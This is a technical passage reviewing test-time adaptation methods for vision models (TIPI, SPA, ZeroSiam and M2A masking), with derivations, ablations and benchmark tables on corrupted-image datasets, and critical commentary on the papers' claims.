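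In a later experiment, the choice of view changed accuracy by up to 13 percentage points. *Improving Entropy-Based Test-Time Adaptation from a Clustering View* (Lin, Lai and colleagues, 2023) extended Tent with a second view of each image. Accuracy on CIFAR-10-C at severity 5 was 82.5% when the second view was a mirror image, 81.8% with added Gaussian noise, 75.5% with random crops and 69.3% with upside-down copies. The method averages the predictions for the two views, so an unsuitable view harms the final prediction directly as well as the training.

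### The update

For each batch, TIPI does the following:

1. It predicts class probabilities $p$ for each original image $x$ and treats them as fixed targets.
2. It looks for the altered copy $x'$ whose prediction $p'$ differs most from $p$, as measured by $\text{KL}(p'\,\|\,p)$. No colour value in the copy may differ from the original by more than 2/255 of the full range.
3. It takes one gradient step on the model to reduce the average of $\text{KL}(p'\,\|\,p)$ over the batch.
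4. It classifies the original images with the new weights.

In an ordinary digital image, 2/255 is two brightness levels, so a red value of 120 can become anything from 118 to 122, a change too small for people to notice.

An exact search for the worst copy would be slow, so step 2 uses a single gradient-sign step. If $g$ is the gradient of the divergence with respect to the pixels, the altered image is

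$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\text{sign}(g), \qquad \epsilon = 2/255$$

Suppose an image has only three pixel values and $g=(3, -0.5, 0.1)$. The step raises the first and third values by $\epsilon$ and lowers the second by $\epsilon$. To a first approximation, this increases the divergence by $\epsilon(3+0.5+0.1)=3.6\epsilon$, the most that any change within the limit can achieve. Random signs would give an average increase of zero. A CIFAR image has 3,072 such values, so many small effects can add up to a large change in the prediction. (At the original image itself, the divergence is at its minimum and its gradient is zero. The step therefore has to start slightly off the original, for example after adding a little random noise.)

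Like Tent, TIPI trains only the scales and shifts of the normalisation layers. In networks with batch normalisation, it keeps separate means and variances for the original and altered images because their activations are quite different. Both groups use the same scales and shifts.

The loss contains no information about which class is correct, so even a wrong prediction on the original image becomes the target for the altered copy. Any improvement must come indirectly, through the changes that the new scales and shifts make to predictions on the original images. One plausible reason this helps is that the model comes to depend less on the faint patterns that corruption often destroys.

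### Stop-gradient and the direction of the divergence

Virtual adversarial training, an older method for learning from a mixture of labelled and unlabelled images, uses a very similar loss. Its labelled images usually keep the network from collapsing to a constant output, but TIPI has no labelled images. Nguyen and colleagues therefore consider the stop-gradient in step 1 extremely important, and argue that the network would easily collapse without it. An ablation of a related method in *Self-Bootstrapping for Versatile Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) supports this argument. Removing the stop-gradient cut a vision transformer's accuracy on ImageNet-C from 70.1% to 4.9%.

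TIPI also compared different divergences. Almost all of them improved accuracy, but the reverse KL divergence, $\text{KL}(p'\,\|\,p)$, did better than the forward one, $\text{KL}(p\,\|\,p')$. The paper conjectures that reverse KL works better because the logarithm in its gradient reduces the gradient's variance. For a class with original probability $p$ and altered probability $p'$, the derivative with respect to $p'$ is $-p/p'$ for forward KL and $\log(p'/p)+1$ for reverse KL. If $p=0.5$ and $p'=0.01$, these are $-50$ and about $-2.9$.

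This explanation is incomplete, because the softmax cancels the extreme values. A probability near zero barely changes when its class score changes. The derivative of forward KL with respect to the score is therefore just $p'-p$, which never exceeds 1 in size. The table gives the size of the gradient with respect to the class scores for two classes.

| Original prediction | Altered prediction | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
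|---|---|---|---|
| (0.99, 0.01) | (0.50, 0.50) | 0.49 | 1.15 |
| (0.50, 0.50) | (0.99, 0.01) | 0.49 | 0.05 |

Reverse KL pushes much harder when the original prediction is confident and the altered one is not, and barely pushes in the opposite case. Forward KL pushes equally hard in both cases. Confident predictions are more often right, so this weighting may explain reverse KL's advantage better than lower variance does.

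### The bound

Nguyen and colleagues justify the loss with a bound on the model's error. They measure error as the distance between the true class probabilities $y(x)$ and the predicted ones $p(x)$, summed over classes:

$$\|y(x)-p(x)\|_1 = \sum_k |y_k(x)-p_k(x)|$$

This distance is at most 2. If the true class is certain, the distance is twice the total probability the model gives to the wrong classes. A model that gives the right class a probability of 70% therefore has an error of 0.6.

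Let $h(x)$ be the largest KL divergence that any allowed alteration of $x$ can produce, and let $x^t$ be an altered copy. The bound is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|y(x)-p(x)\|_1 \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\sqrt{2h(x)} \;+\; \mathbb{E}\,\|y(x^t)-p(x^t)\|_1$$

The left side is the loss on the test distribution. The right side is the loss on the altered images plus a transformed version of the invariance penalty.

The proof needs only two standard inequalities. By the triangle inequality, going from $y(x)$ to $p(x)$ directly is no longer than going through $y(x^t)$ and $p(x^t)$:

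$$\|y(x)-p(x)\|_1 \le \|y(x)-y(x^t)\|_1 + \|y(x^t)-p(x^t)\|_1 + \|p(x^t)-p(x)\|_1$$

The bound assumes that the alteration preserves all the information about the label, which makes the first term on the right zero. The second term is the error on the altered image. For the third, Pinsker's inequality bounds the distance between two distributions by the square root of twice their KL divergence, in either direction. That divergence is at most $h(x)$, and averaging over images gives the result.

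A penalty of 0.02 on every image contributes $\sqrt{2\times0.02}=0.2$, a tenth of the maximum distance. This is equivalent to moving about ten percentage points of probability from one class to another. For example, predictions of (0.7, 0.3) and (0.6, 0.4) are 0.2 apart and have a KL divergence of about 0.02. Because of the square root, halving the contribution to 0.1 requires reducing the penalty to a quarter, 0.005.

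### Why a small penalty is not enough

The bound holds for every model, including a useless one that gives each of ten classes a probability of 10% whatever the image. This model's penalty is zero, and its error is $0.9+9\times0.1=1.8$ on both the test images and the altered images, so the bound reduces to $1.8\le1.8$. The second term can be as large as the loss it is supposed to limit, and measuring it requires labels.

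Nguyen and colleagues therefore consider an ideal case in which some of the alterations turn test images back into clean ones. The second term is then the loss on clean images, which is usually small. If it is 0.1 and the penalty contributes 0.2, the loss on corrupted images is at most 0.3, so the model gives the right class a probability of at least 85% on average. This bound also assumes that the model stays accurate on clean images while it adapts.

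TIPI acknowledges that the ideal case is unrealistic. Moving each pixel value by two levels can't remove heavy fog or sharpen a blurred photograph. The paper argues instead that these perturbations simulate Gaussian noise, Gaussian blur and JPEG compression well. But the argument above requires perturbations that undo the corruption, and adding a little more noise to a noisy image doesn't bring it closer to a clean one.

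Only corrupted images are available at test time. If the method could start from clean images, simulating the corruption would be useful, because the same proof would bound the loss on corrupted images by the loss on clean images plus a penalty measured on clean images.

The assumption about labels may also fail. If an alteration destroys some of the information about the class, the first term of the triangle inequality is no longer zero and must be added to the bound. A change of two brightness levels rarely matters to a person, but it could erase a faint pattern that predicts the class. For larger changes in appearance, such as from computer-rendered objects to real ones, Nguyen and colleagues only conjecture that a network robust to small local changes will also cope better with large ones. The case for TIPI therefore depends on its experimental results.

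### Results with small batches

A self-driving car processes a few frames at a time and can't wait for a batch of 200, so Nguyen and colleagues tested batches as small as two images. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The CIFAR results use a WideResNet-28 at severity 5, and the ImageNet-C results use a ResNet-50 and are averaged over all five severities.

| Dataset | Batch size | New statistics | Tent | TIPI |
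|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C (unadapted: 56.5) | 2 | 61.8 | 17.4 | 78.6 |
| | 10 | 75.1 | 74.0 | 80.3 |
| | 50 | 78.9 | 81.0 | 81.2 |
| | 200 | 79.6 | 81.4 | 81.5 |
| CIFAR-100-C (unadapted: 37.5) | 2 | 26.0 | 1.5 | 56.3 |
| | 10 | 54.1 | 39.8 | 64.1 |
| | 50 | 59.5 | 64.4 | 65.5 |
| | 200 | 60.7 | 65.7 | 65.8 |
| ImageNet-C (unadapted: 39.5) | 2 | 13.9 | 0.8 | 45.2 |
| | 8 | 42.8 | 44.3 | 56.7 |
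| | 32 | 48.9 | 56.8 | 58.3 |
| | 64 | 49.9 | 57.3 | 58.4 |

With large batches, TIPI beats Tent by only 0.1 points on the CIFAR sets and 1.1 points on ImageNet-C. With two images per batch, Tent's accuracy is close to chance on CIFAR-100-C and ImageNet-C, while TIPI still beats the unadapted model on all three datasets. TIPI loses accuracy as batches shrink, by 2.9 points on CIFAR-10-C and 13.2 on ImageNet-C. A third method, T3A, replaces the final layer with a comparison to stored class examples. Its accuracy hardly depends on batch size but is far below TIPI's, at about 58% on CIFAR-10-C and 30% on ImageNet-C.

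The small-batch results may reflect the difference between the two losses less than they seem to. Tent takes one step per batch, so going through 10,000 images takes 50 steps with batches of 200 and 5,000 steps with batches of two. If the learning rate stays the same, the weights can move much further over those extra steps. The smaller batches also give noisier gradients. Lin and colleagues also found that Tent's accuracy on CIFAR-10-C collapsed to 17.1% with batches of two. When they made the simple change of accumulating gradients and updating the model only once every 200 images, accuracy rose by 43.6 points, to about 61%. Much of Tent's collapse therefore comes from how often it updates the model.

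The remaining 18 points or so may have more to do with normalisation. A mean and variance from two images are very noisy, so new statistics alone reach 61.8% with batches of two, almost the same as Tent with accumulated gradients. TIPI does 16.8 points better than new statistics at this batch size but only 1.9 points better with batches of 200. Averaging the statistics over many batches would remove much of this noise, but the comparison includes no version of Tent that does so. *The Batch Size Can Be One* avoids the problem for single images by keeping the source statistics in networks with batch normalisation and adapting only the scales and shifts. Without a test that gives Tent and TIPI the same statistics and number of updates, it is hard to say how much of the advantage comes from the invariance loss.

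Extra computation doesn't explain TIPI's advantage over Tent. TIPI takes about twice as long because it has to find the altered images, so Nguyen and colleagues also ran Tent with two steps per batch on VisDA-C, the dataset of rendered and real objects. With batches of 128, the second step raised Tent's accuracy from 62.0% to 63.2%, still below TIPI's 64.5%. With batches of two, it lowered Tent's accuracy from 12.3% to 10.0%, while TIPI reached 51.2%. TIPI processed about 160 images per second on one graphics card, far faster than MEMO.

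### Later comparisons

Lin and colleagues found that TIPI was clearly less accurate than Tent at a batch size of 100 and corruption severity 5.

| Dataset and network | Unadapted | New statistics | Tent | TIPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C, WideResNet-28 | 56.5 | 79.7 | 81.5 | 79.9 |
| CIFAR-10-C, ResNet-50 | 74.0 | 76.2 | 75.0 | 70.3 |
| CIFAR-100-C, WideResNet-28 | 8.8 | 51.0 | 48.8 | 35.0 |
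| ImageNet-C, ResNet-50 | 18.0 | 32.2 | 41.8 | 34.0 |

On the CIFAR-10-C ResNet-50, TIPI is less accurate than the unadapted model. But the comparison may be unfair, because every method used the same optimiser and learning rate. On the same WideResNet-28, TIPI reached 81.2% and 81.5% in the original experiments, with batches of 50 and 200, but only 79.9% here with batches of 100, which suggests that the shared settings didn't suit it. Tent, however, matched its earlier results. The CIFAR-100-C source model was also very weak, at 8.8% accuracy compared with 37.5% in the original experiments. TIPI evidently needs tuning, which is a disadvantage when the test images have no labels.

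The results for individual corruptions on the WideResNet-28 fit the argument that the perturbations simulate noise and JPEG compression well, but give it no support for blur:

| CIFAR-10-C corruption | New statistics | Tent | TIPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 71.9 | 75.7 | 75.2 |
| Shot noise | 73.8 | 77.1 | 77.1 |
| Impulse noise | 63.9 | 67.8 | 67.4 |
| JPEG compression | 72.9 | 75.4 | 77.8 |
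| Defocus blur | 87.4 | 87.7 | 84.7 |
| Motion blur | 86.2 | 86.9 | 82.8 |
| Fog | 84.9 | 86.2 | 83.5 |
| Contrast | 86.7 | 87.8 | 85.5 |

TIPI improves on new statistics alone by more than three points on each kind of noise and by almost five on JPEG compression, where it also beats Tent. It does worse than new statistics alone on defocus blur, motion blur, fog and contrast. Nguyen and colleagues rejected ordinary augmentations because their benefits varied between corruptions, but TIPI's benefits also vary in this comparison.

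The published version of TIPI may not be the strongest. On their code page, Nguyen and colleagues write that training every layer except the last works much better than training only the scales and shifts, and that skipping unreliable images, as EATA does, also helps significantly. *TeSLA* (Tomar, Vray and colleagues, 2023) applies the adversarial idea to augmentations, automatically searching for difficult ones instead of changing individual pixels.

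## SPA: learning from a degraded copy

In *Self-Bootstrapping for Versatile Test-Time Adaptation*, Niu, Chen and colleagues present SPA, a method meant to work for object detection as well as classification. SPA visibly degrades each test image and trains the model to give the same answer for the degraded copy as for the original. TIPI instead trains on changes too small for people to see.

### The one-way scheme

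SPA uses the model's prediction on the original test image as the target for its prediction on a degraded copy. A stop-gradient on the target ensures that gradients flow only through the branch that processes the copy. The copy contains less information than the original, so its prediction is usually worse, and training should improve it by moving it towards the original's. Both images pass through the same normalisation layers, whose scales and shifts SPA updates, so learning to cope with further damage may also improve the model's predictions on the original, which is itself corrupted.

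With $x$ for the original, $v$ for the copy and $\text{sg}$ for the stop-gradient, the loss for one image is

$$L = S(v,x)\; D\big(p(v),\ \text{sg}[p(x)]\big)$$

where $D$ is the KL divergence. The factor $S$ is 1 if the original's highest class probability exceeds the copy's, and 0 otherwise. If the original gets 80% for "cat" and the copy gets 60%, the image counts. If the original's top probability is 50% and the copy's is 90%, SPA skips the image. TIPI's reverse KL divergence has a similar effect, but by degrees. The rule compares only confidence, so a confident mistake on the original still becomes a target.

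Only the copy's features pass through an extra trainable layer, the projector, just before the final classification layer. The projector starts as the identity, which leaves the features unchanged, so adaptation begins from the source model's own predictions. It is meant to prevent collapse, like the predictor in Chen and He's experiments.

### Amplitude, phase and noise

SPA makes one of its copies with the Fourier transform, which rewrites an image as a sum of waves. Low-frequency waves have broad stripes that span much of the picture, and high-frequency waves have fine stripes that alternate every few pixels. Each wave has an amplitude, or strength, and a phase, which determines where its bright stripes fall.

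A row of four pixels with brightness 6, 4, 2, 4 is the sum of a constant 4 and a wave of amplitude 2 that peaks at the first pixel. Setting the wave's amplitude to zero leaves 4, 4, 4, 4. Shifting its phase by a quarter of a cycle instead gives 4, 6, 4, 2, which has the same contrast but moves the bright spot to the second pixel. SPA does not change the phases because they carry most of the information about where things are.

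In the first copy, a mask removes a random 20% of the amplitudes within a central block of low frequencies. The block is a fifth of the spectrum's height and a fifth of its width, so it contains 4% of all frequencies, and the mask removes only about 0.8% of the total. This still alters the picture considerably, because photographs have most of their power in the low frequencies.

The second copy mixes the image with Gaussian noise $\epsilon$:

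$$v = (1-\gamma)\,x + \gamma\,\epsilon, \qquad \gamma = 0.4$$

A pixel value of 1.0 combined with a noise value of −0.5 becomes $0.6\times1.0-0.4\times0.5=0.4$. Noise adds power at high frequencies, where masking would remove little. For classification, SPA also learns how much noise to add to each patch of 16 by 16 pixels. It adjusts the amounts to raise the loss while keeping their mean at 0.4, so it searches for difficult copies much as TIPI does, but more coarsely.

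Applying the mask and the noise to a single copy raises speed from 79 to 125 images per second but lowers accuracy on ImageNet-C from 70.1% to 69.0%.

### Results on ImageNet-C

The table gives accuracy in per cent for ViT-Base at severity 5. ActMAD uses statistics matching.

| Method | All fifteen corruptions | Fog | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 55.5 | 65.7 | 32.6 |
| Tent | 59.6 | 2.3 | 67.4 |
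| CoTTA | 61.7 | 71.5 | 9.7 |
| ActMAD | 66.3 | 73.5 | 62.3 |
| EATA | 67.8 | 73.1 | 67.0 |
| SPA | 70.1 | 75.3 | 65.2 |
| SPA with ActMAD and Tent | 71.6 | 77.2 | 67.8 |

Tent and CoTTA have low averages partly because each fails on one corruption. Without fog, Tent would average 63.7%, and without contrast, CoTTA would average 65.4%. Both would still be well behind SPA. EATA is a closer competitor, 2.3 points behind SPA. SPA outperforms all the baselines on fourteen corruptions, but Tent and EATA are both better on contrast, contrary to Niu and colleagues' claim that SPA outperforms them on every corruption.

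The 71.6% may make the combined method look slightly better than it is, because its clean statistics come from ImageNet's validation images, which are the uncorrupted originals of the test images. A deployed system would have to use other clean images.

Training on noisy copies accounts for only a small part of SPA's gain on noisy images. On Gaussian noise, the unadapted model reaches 56.8%, SPA with the frequency mask alone reaches 62.6%, and adding the noisy copies brings it to 64.0%.

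SPA's lead is smaller on images without artificial corruption. It averages 59.0% across three image sets (artistic renditions, difficult photographs and sketches), compared with 58.0% for EATA and 51.6% without adaptation.

### Detecting objects in three dimensions

A detector for self-driving cars may have to estimate the position, size and distance of each car or pedestrian from one camera image. Cropping and enlarging the image changes how these appear, so the original's predictions become wrong targets for the copy. Frequency masks and noise leave every object in place, so the original's predictions can still serve as targets.

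Entropy minimisation works on class probabilities, so it can't be applied to a single predicted distance in metres. A consistency loss can still compare two predicted distances. SPA penalises the absolute difference between the two predictions for the boxes and uses the KL divergence for the object classes, as before.

Niu and colleagues tested this at severity 1 on KITTI-C, a set of driving scenes with thirteen corruptions. They measured average precision, which is higher when a detector finds objects with sufficiently accurate boxes. MonoTTA is an adaptation method designed for this task.

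| Method | Cars | Pedestrians | Cyclists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 13.0 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| New statistics | 25.1 | 8.2 | 8.5 |
| Tent | 27.6 | 8.6 | 8.7 |
| MonoTTA | 32.4 | 9.5 | 8.9 |
| SPA | 33.8 | 11.9 | 9.5 |

New normalisation statistics alone give more than half of SPA's improvement for cars and about four-fifths for cyclists. SPA still has the best score in each column, and its largest lead over MonoTTA is on pedestrians.

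The choice of views matters a great deal for this task. On fog, Niu and colleagues replaced SPA's views with the standard augmentations of SimCLR, such as random cropping and resizing. SimCLR is the contrastive method whose loss TTT++ uses. With these augmentations, the score for pedestrians was 5.7, compared with 8.6 for new statistics alone and 11.1 for SPA's own views. The score for cyclists was 6.6, compared with 9.7 for SPA's own views, which was no better than new statistics alone.

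Aligning the boxes helps even without aligning the classes. Averaged over the three kinds of object on fog, new statistics score 13.9, aligning only the boxes scores 16.6, aligning only the classes scores 17.4, and aligning both scores 18.4.

### Removing one part at a time

| Version of SPA | ImageNet-C accuracy | Cars in fog, average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 70.1 | 34.4 |
| Without stop-gradient | 4.9 | 24.0 |
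| Without sample selection | 69.4 | 28.0 |
| Without low-frequency masking | 65.6 | 31.0 |
| Without noise | 67.7 | 31.4 |

Without the stop-gradient, the original's prediction can also move towards the copy's, and the classifier ends up far below its unadapted 55.5%. The detector does not collapse and still scores about as well on cars as with new statistics alone (23.3), though it does worse on pedestrians and cyclists. It may not have had time to collapse, since each corruption has only 3,769 driving scenes, compared with 50,000 ImageNet images for the classifier. *A Minimal Model of Representation Collapse* (2026) reports a small experiment on handwritten digits in which early learning was the same with and without a stop-gradient, and the classes' features merged only later in training. That was a single run of 200 epochs, so it is at best suggestive evidence that collapse can come late.

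Sample selection adds only 0.7 points for classification but 6.4 for cars in fog. A simple comparison of confidence therefore seems useful when the initial predictions are poor.

The ablation does not test the projector, so it is hard to say how much SPA needs it. Experiments on learning features from scratch suggest that it could be essential. Chen and He found that even a one-way loss with a stop-gradient failed without a predictor. *How Does SimSiam Avoid Collapse Without Negative Samples?* (2022) reports that the predictor's position matters too, with accuracy of 66.62% when it was on the branch that trains and 1% when it was on the target's branch. SPA puts its projector on the branch that trains. But TIPI has a stop-gradient and no extra layer, and it usually improves on the source model, so a network that starts out as a good classifier may not need one.

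### How averages hide collapse

Niu and colleagues also ran SPA with other views that keep objects in place. The table gives ImageNet-C accuracy in per cent, with three of the fifteen corruptions shown separately.

| View | All fifteen | Gaussian noise | Fog | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (unadapted) | 55.5 | 56.8 | 65.7 | 32.6 |
| Greyscale | 62.3 | 59.7 | 72.5 | 0.4 |
| Brightness change | 50.5 | 38.4 | 4.9 | 0.8 |
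| Gaussian blur | 25.4 | 3.2 | 73.9 | 6.5 |
| High-frequency mask | 16.8 | 4.3 | 22.9 | 2.3 |
| Low-frequency mask | 67.8 | 62.6 | 74.8 | 65.7 |
| Noise | 65.6 | 63.6 | 68.4 | 21.6 |
| Low-frequency mask and noise | 70.1 | 64.0 | 75.3 | 65.2 |

Greyscale views beat both Tent and CoTTA in the first column, but on low-contrast images they reduce the model's accuracy from 32.6% to 0.4%. On the other fourteen corruptions they average 66.7%, against 70.4% for SPA's own views, so about half of the overall gap between the two comes from low-contrast images.

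A collapse in accuracy on one corruption can reverse a ranking. The low-frequency mask has a higher average accuracy than noise, but excluding the contrast corruption, noise leads 68.7% to 68.0%. Using both views combines noise's higher accuracy on snow and frost with the mask's stability on contrast.

Gaussian blur has the opposite problem. Its average result is very poor, but blurred copies raise accuracy by 8.2 points on fog and 2.5 points on brightness. They severely reduce accuracy on most other corruptions, so they are safe to use only when fog is the only corruption expected.

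The paper's explanation for why high-frequency masking fails is incomplete. The paper argues that photographs have little power at high frequencies, so the masked copy differs too little from the original to teach the model anything. But a nearly identical copy would give a loss near zero and leave accuracy close to the unadapted model's 55.5%, and accuracy instead fell to 16.8%. Blurring also removes fine detail and also fails, so the removal itself seems to do harm. A plausible reason on noisy images is that removing fine detail also removes noise, so the copy may be cleaner than the original, and the one-way scheme then trains the model in the wrong direction. That wouldn't explain why both views fail on images that are already blurred.

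Low-frequency masks aren't safe in every setting either. *Family Matters* (Doloriel, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that transformers collapsed with frequency masks that covered much more of the spectrum.

For classification on ImageNet-C, SimCLR's augmentations are nearly as good as the Fourier views. SPA reaches 68.1% with them, two points less than with the Fourier views but still slightly better than EATA. It reaches 64.9% with random masks over parts of the image and 63.5% with AugMix. The main advantage of the Fourier views is in detection.

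### ZeroSiam: asymmetry without views

If SPA works because its two branches differ, it might be possible to keep the difference and drop the degraded copies. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *ZeroSiam*, did this for entropy minimisation. (The two lead authors are the same as SPA's.)

The network computes the features of each image once. On one branch they go straight to the classification layer and give a prediction $r$, which serves as the target behind a stop-gradient. On the other branch they first pass through a predictor, a single linear layer that starts as the identity, and give a prediction $o$. The loss is

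$$L = H(o) + \text{KL}(o\,\|\,r) + \text{KL}(r\,\|\,o)$$

The first term is Tent's entropy, and the others penalise the two branches for disagreeing. Suppose the target is $r=(0.7, 0.3)$.

| Prediction $o$ | Entropy | Sum of divergences | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.7, 0.3) | 0.61 | 0 | 0.61 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| (0.99, 0.01) | 0.06 | 1.09 | 1.14 |

A moderate increase in confidence lowers the loss slightly, but a large increase nearly doubles it. Tent's loss would keep falling with each row of the table. Apart from a constant, ZeroSiam's loss is the symmetric cross-entropy that RMT applies between student and teacher, but ZeroSiam computes both predictions from the same features.

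Chen and colleagues tested the parts on a difficult stream, ImageNet-C at severity 5 with the images sorted by class. This sorting can lead the model to predict one class for everything. Their ViT-Base has different weights from the one in the SPA experiments and starts from a much lower accuracy.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unadapted | 29.9 |
| Tent | 47.3 |
| ZeroSiam without stop-gradient | 38.5 |
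| ZeroSiam with a fixed random predictor | 60.7 |
| ZeroSiam | 64.1 |

The fixed predictor, which is the identity plus a little random noise, still gives four-fifths of ZeroSiam's advantage over Tent. A deeper predictor gives no further gain (64.0%). Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from making the branches different and keeping them close together, and how they differ matters much less. When Chen and He trained from scratch, a fixed random predictor got only 1.5%, so this result too may depend on starting with a trained classifier.

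The loss still reaches its minimum of zero if both branches always predict "cat" with certainty, so the paper goes too far in arguing that the asymmetry rules out constant predictions as minima. Its theorem assumes that the target's predictions stay away from collapse, which is a large part of what it would need to prove. The theorem also requires the weight on the divergences to be larger than the starting loss divided by a lower bound on the target's entropy. Because the branches start out identical, the starting loss equals the target's entropy and this ratio is at least 1. The weight must therefore be greater than 1, and ZeroSiam doesn't meet this condition because it uses a weight of exactly 1.

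The experiments are more convincing. ZeroSiam's accuracy on fog stayed at about 72% after it first adapted to pure noise, while the accuracy of CETA, another entropy method, fell from 67.3% to 27.2%. Over five passes through the test set, Tent's accuracy fell from 47.9% to 41.3% and ZeroSiam's rose from 62.6% to 65.7%. ZeroSiam's advantage can disappear on easy streams. When the images are shuffled, it reaches 62.6% with the same ViT-Base, close to EATA's 61.5% and slightly below the 63.1% of COME, a method that limits how confident the model can become. Smaller networks, which collapse more easily, benefit more from ZeroSiam.

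Chen and colleagues compared SPA directly with other methods in a stress test where the methods adapt only to images that the source model gets wrong. Choosing those images requires labels, so the test is not a realistic deployment, but it shows what happens when every initial prediction is wrong. They then measured accuracy on all the images. The memory and time figures are for ViT-Base with batches of 64, and the times cover 50,000 images.

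| Method | ResNet-50 accuracy | ViT-Base accuracy | Memory (GB) | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 30.6 | 29.9 | – | – |
| Tent | 13.4 | 30.7 | 7.8 | 113 |
| SPA | 45.0 | 60.3 | 28.1 | 275 |
| ZeroSiam | 46.2 | 64.5 | 7.8 | 113 |

ZeroSiam outperforms SPA on both networks without making any altered copies, so stable adaptation doesn't require views. But asymmetry alone isn't enough for SPA, whose accuracy fell to 16.8% with high-frequency masks despite the stop-gradient. Most likely, asymmetry restrains collapse, while the views in SPA and the entropy term in ZeroSiam supply a useful direction for learning. A next experiment could add SPA's views to ZeroSiam to test whether they still improve accuracy once the model is stable. Chen and colleagues combined ZeroSiam with EATA and with DeYO, a similar method, but not with SPA.

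For a system with little time per image, neither may be the best choice. *Tempora* (Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo, 2026) tested both on a vision transformer, either penalising slow predictions or limiting the time for adaptation. NEO, which adapts without gradient steps, came first in 81 of 225 cases on ImageNet-C, although it never had the highest accuracy when time was unlimited.

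## The masking experiment: one loss, five kinds of view

SPA collapsed when its mask covered high frequencies instead of low ones, so the choice of view can determine whether adaptation works. Comparisons between methods rarely isolate this choice, because methods with different views usually also use different losses and safeguards. In *Family Matters*, Doloriel and colleagues built a deliberately simple method, M2A (Mask to Adapt), and varied only what its views leave out.

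### Earlier masking methods

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches, usually 16 by 16 pixels, and treats each patch as one unit of input. Hiding some patches is a simple way to make a harder view. Two earlier methods for continual streams do this, and they differ mainly in which patches they hide.

*Continual-MAE* (2023) introduced a method that hides the patches whose features seem to have shifted most. To find them, it runs the network repeatedly with random units switched off and measures how much the results vary. It then trains the model to reconstruct the edge directions in the hidden patches and to make the same prediction from the masked view as from the original. Maharana and colleagues object that edge directions may carry too little information about the class when images change severely, and that the repeated runs take a lot of computation.

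Han, Na and Hwang (2025), in *Ranked Entropy Minimization for Continual Test-Time Adaptation*, instead hide the patches that the network attends to most, which tend to contain the object. Their method, REM, makes three views with 0%, 10% and 20% of the patches hidden. Error and entropy both rise with the hidden share, so REM uses each view's prediction as a target for the more heavily masked ones. It also adds a penalty when a view is less certain than a more heavily masked one:

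$$\max(0,\; H_{\text{less}} - H_{\text{more}} + m)$$

Here $H_{\text{less}}$ and $H_{\text{more}}$ are the entropies of the less and more heavily masked views, and $m$ is a margin. With $m=0$, if $H_{\text{less}}=0.5$ and $H_{\text{more}}=0.4$, the penalty is 0.1 and the update makes the less-masked prediction more confident. If $H_{\text{less}}=0.3$ and $H_{\text{more}}=0.5$, there is no penalty, whereas Tent would keep lowering the entropy.

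On a continual stream of ImageNet-C, REM's error was 39.2%, compared with 42.5% for Continual-MAE and 35.7% for a model that trained on the true labels. REM took 17 minutes and Continual-MAE took an hour.

### The set-up

M2A keeps REM's three masking levels and its consistency loss, but it chooses what to mask at random and replaces the ranking penalty with ordinary entropy minimisation. For each batch it does the following:

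1. It makes two masked copies of each image, one with 10% masked and one with 20%, and keeps the original as the third view.
2. It computes a consistency loss that pulls each masked view's prediction towards those of the less-masked views, with a stop-gradient on the targets.
3. It adds the average entropy of the three predictions, multiplied by a weight $\lambda$.
4. It takes one gradient step and carries the new weights forward.

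If $p^{(0)}$, $p^{(1)}$ and $p^{(2)}$ are the predictions in order of masking, the loss is

$$L = -\sum_{r<t}\sum_k p^{(r)}_k \log p^{(t)}_k \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{3}\sum_{t=0}^{2} H(p^{(t)})$$

where $p^{(r)}$ is the fixed target. For predictions of (0.9, 0.1), (0.8, 0.2) and (0.6, 0.4), the three cross-entropies are 0.36, 0.55 and 0.59, and the average entropy is 0.50. The original image's prediction is only ever a target in the consistency loss, so only the entropy term trains the model on that image directly.

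Doloriel and colleagues compared five kinds of mask:

- one contiguous block of patches
- scattered single pixels
- random frequencies from the whole spectrum
- random low frequencies
- random high frequencies

Masking 20% of an image removes different amounts of information depending on the type of mask. Masking a block leaves the remaining pixels untouched, while deleting a frequency changes every pixel. Doloriel and colleagues acknowledge this. The experiment compares masks at equal nominal strength, so mask shape may not explain every difference in the results.

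### One pass and ten passes

The main test is a continual stream of ImageNet-C at severity 5 with ViT-Base. The unadapted model's error is 55.8%. Over a single pass, block masks lower it to 37.4% and low-frequency masks to 43.4%.

With block masks, the error falls from 37.4% in the first pass to 33.3% in the tenth, while with low-frequency masks it rises from 43.6% to 91.7%. Results varied a lot between random seeds, so 91.7% is a poor predictor of a single run's final error.

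In another experiment, Doloriel and colleagues shuffled the corruptions and restored the source weights after each pass. The error with low-frequency masks stayed between 41.6% and 41.9% in all ten passes, so the damage on the long stream seems to come from accumulated updates.

The shuffled streams also make the single-pass advantage of block masks look less certain. The error with block masks was below 38% for six of the orders but between 41.1% and 41.8% for the other four, about the same as with low-frequency masks. The ten-pass stream repeats the same fifteen corruptions, so it can't show whether block masks would still work on CCC, where the mixture of corruptions keeps changing.

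### Transfer to unseen corruptions

A model can also overfit by specialising in the corruptions it has adapted to. To test for this, Doloriel and colleagues adapted each model on ten corruptions, froze it, and measured its error on the other five: brightness, contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression. The table gives average errors in per cent.

| Method | CIFAR-10-C | ImageNet-C |
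|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 25.2 | 49.4 |
| Tent | 22.2 | 46.9 |
| CoTTA | 47.0 | 48.3 |
| REM | 16.0 | 41.9 |
| M2A, block masks | 15.6 | 41.3 |
| M2A, pixel masks | 41.9 | 99.3 |
| M2A, all frequencies | 19.2 | 47.1 |
| M2A, low frequencies | 19.8 | 46.0 |
| M2A, high frequencies | 90.0 | 95.1 |

Block masks transfer best, but more than 80% of their average improvement on each dataset comes from the contrast corruption. On CIFAR-10-C, they reduce the error on low-contrast images from 49.7% to 7.5% but raise it on pixelated images from 24.7% to 31.0%. CoTTA does worse than the unadapted model on all five corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, by between 10.6 points on pixelation and 33.8 points on contrast.

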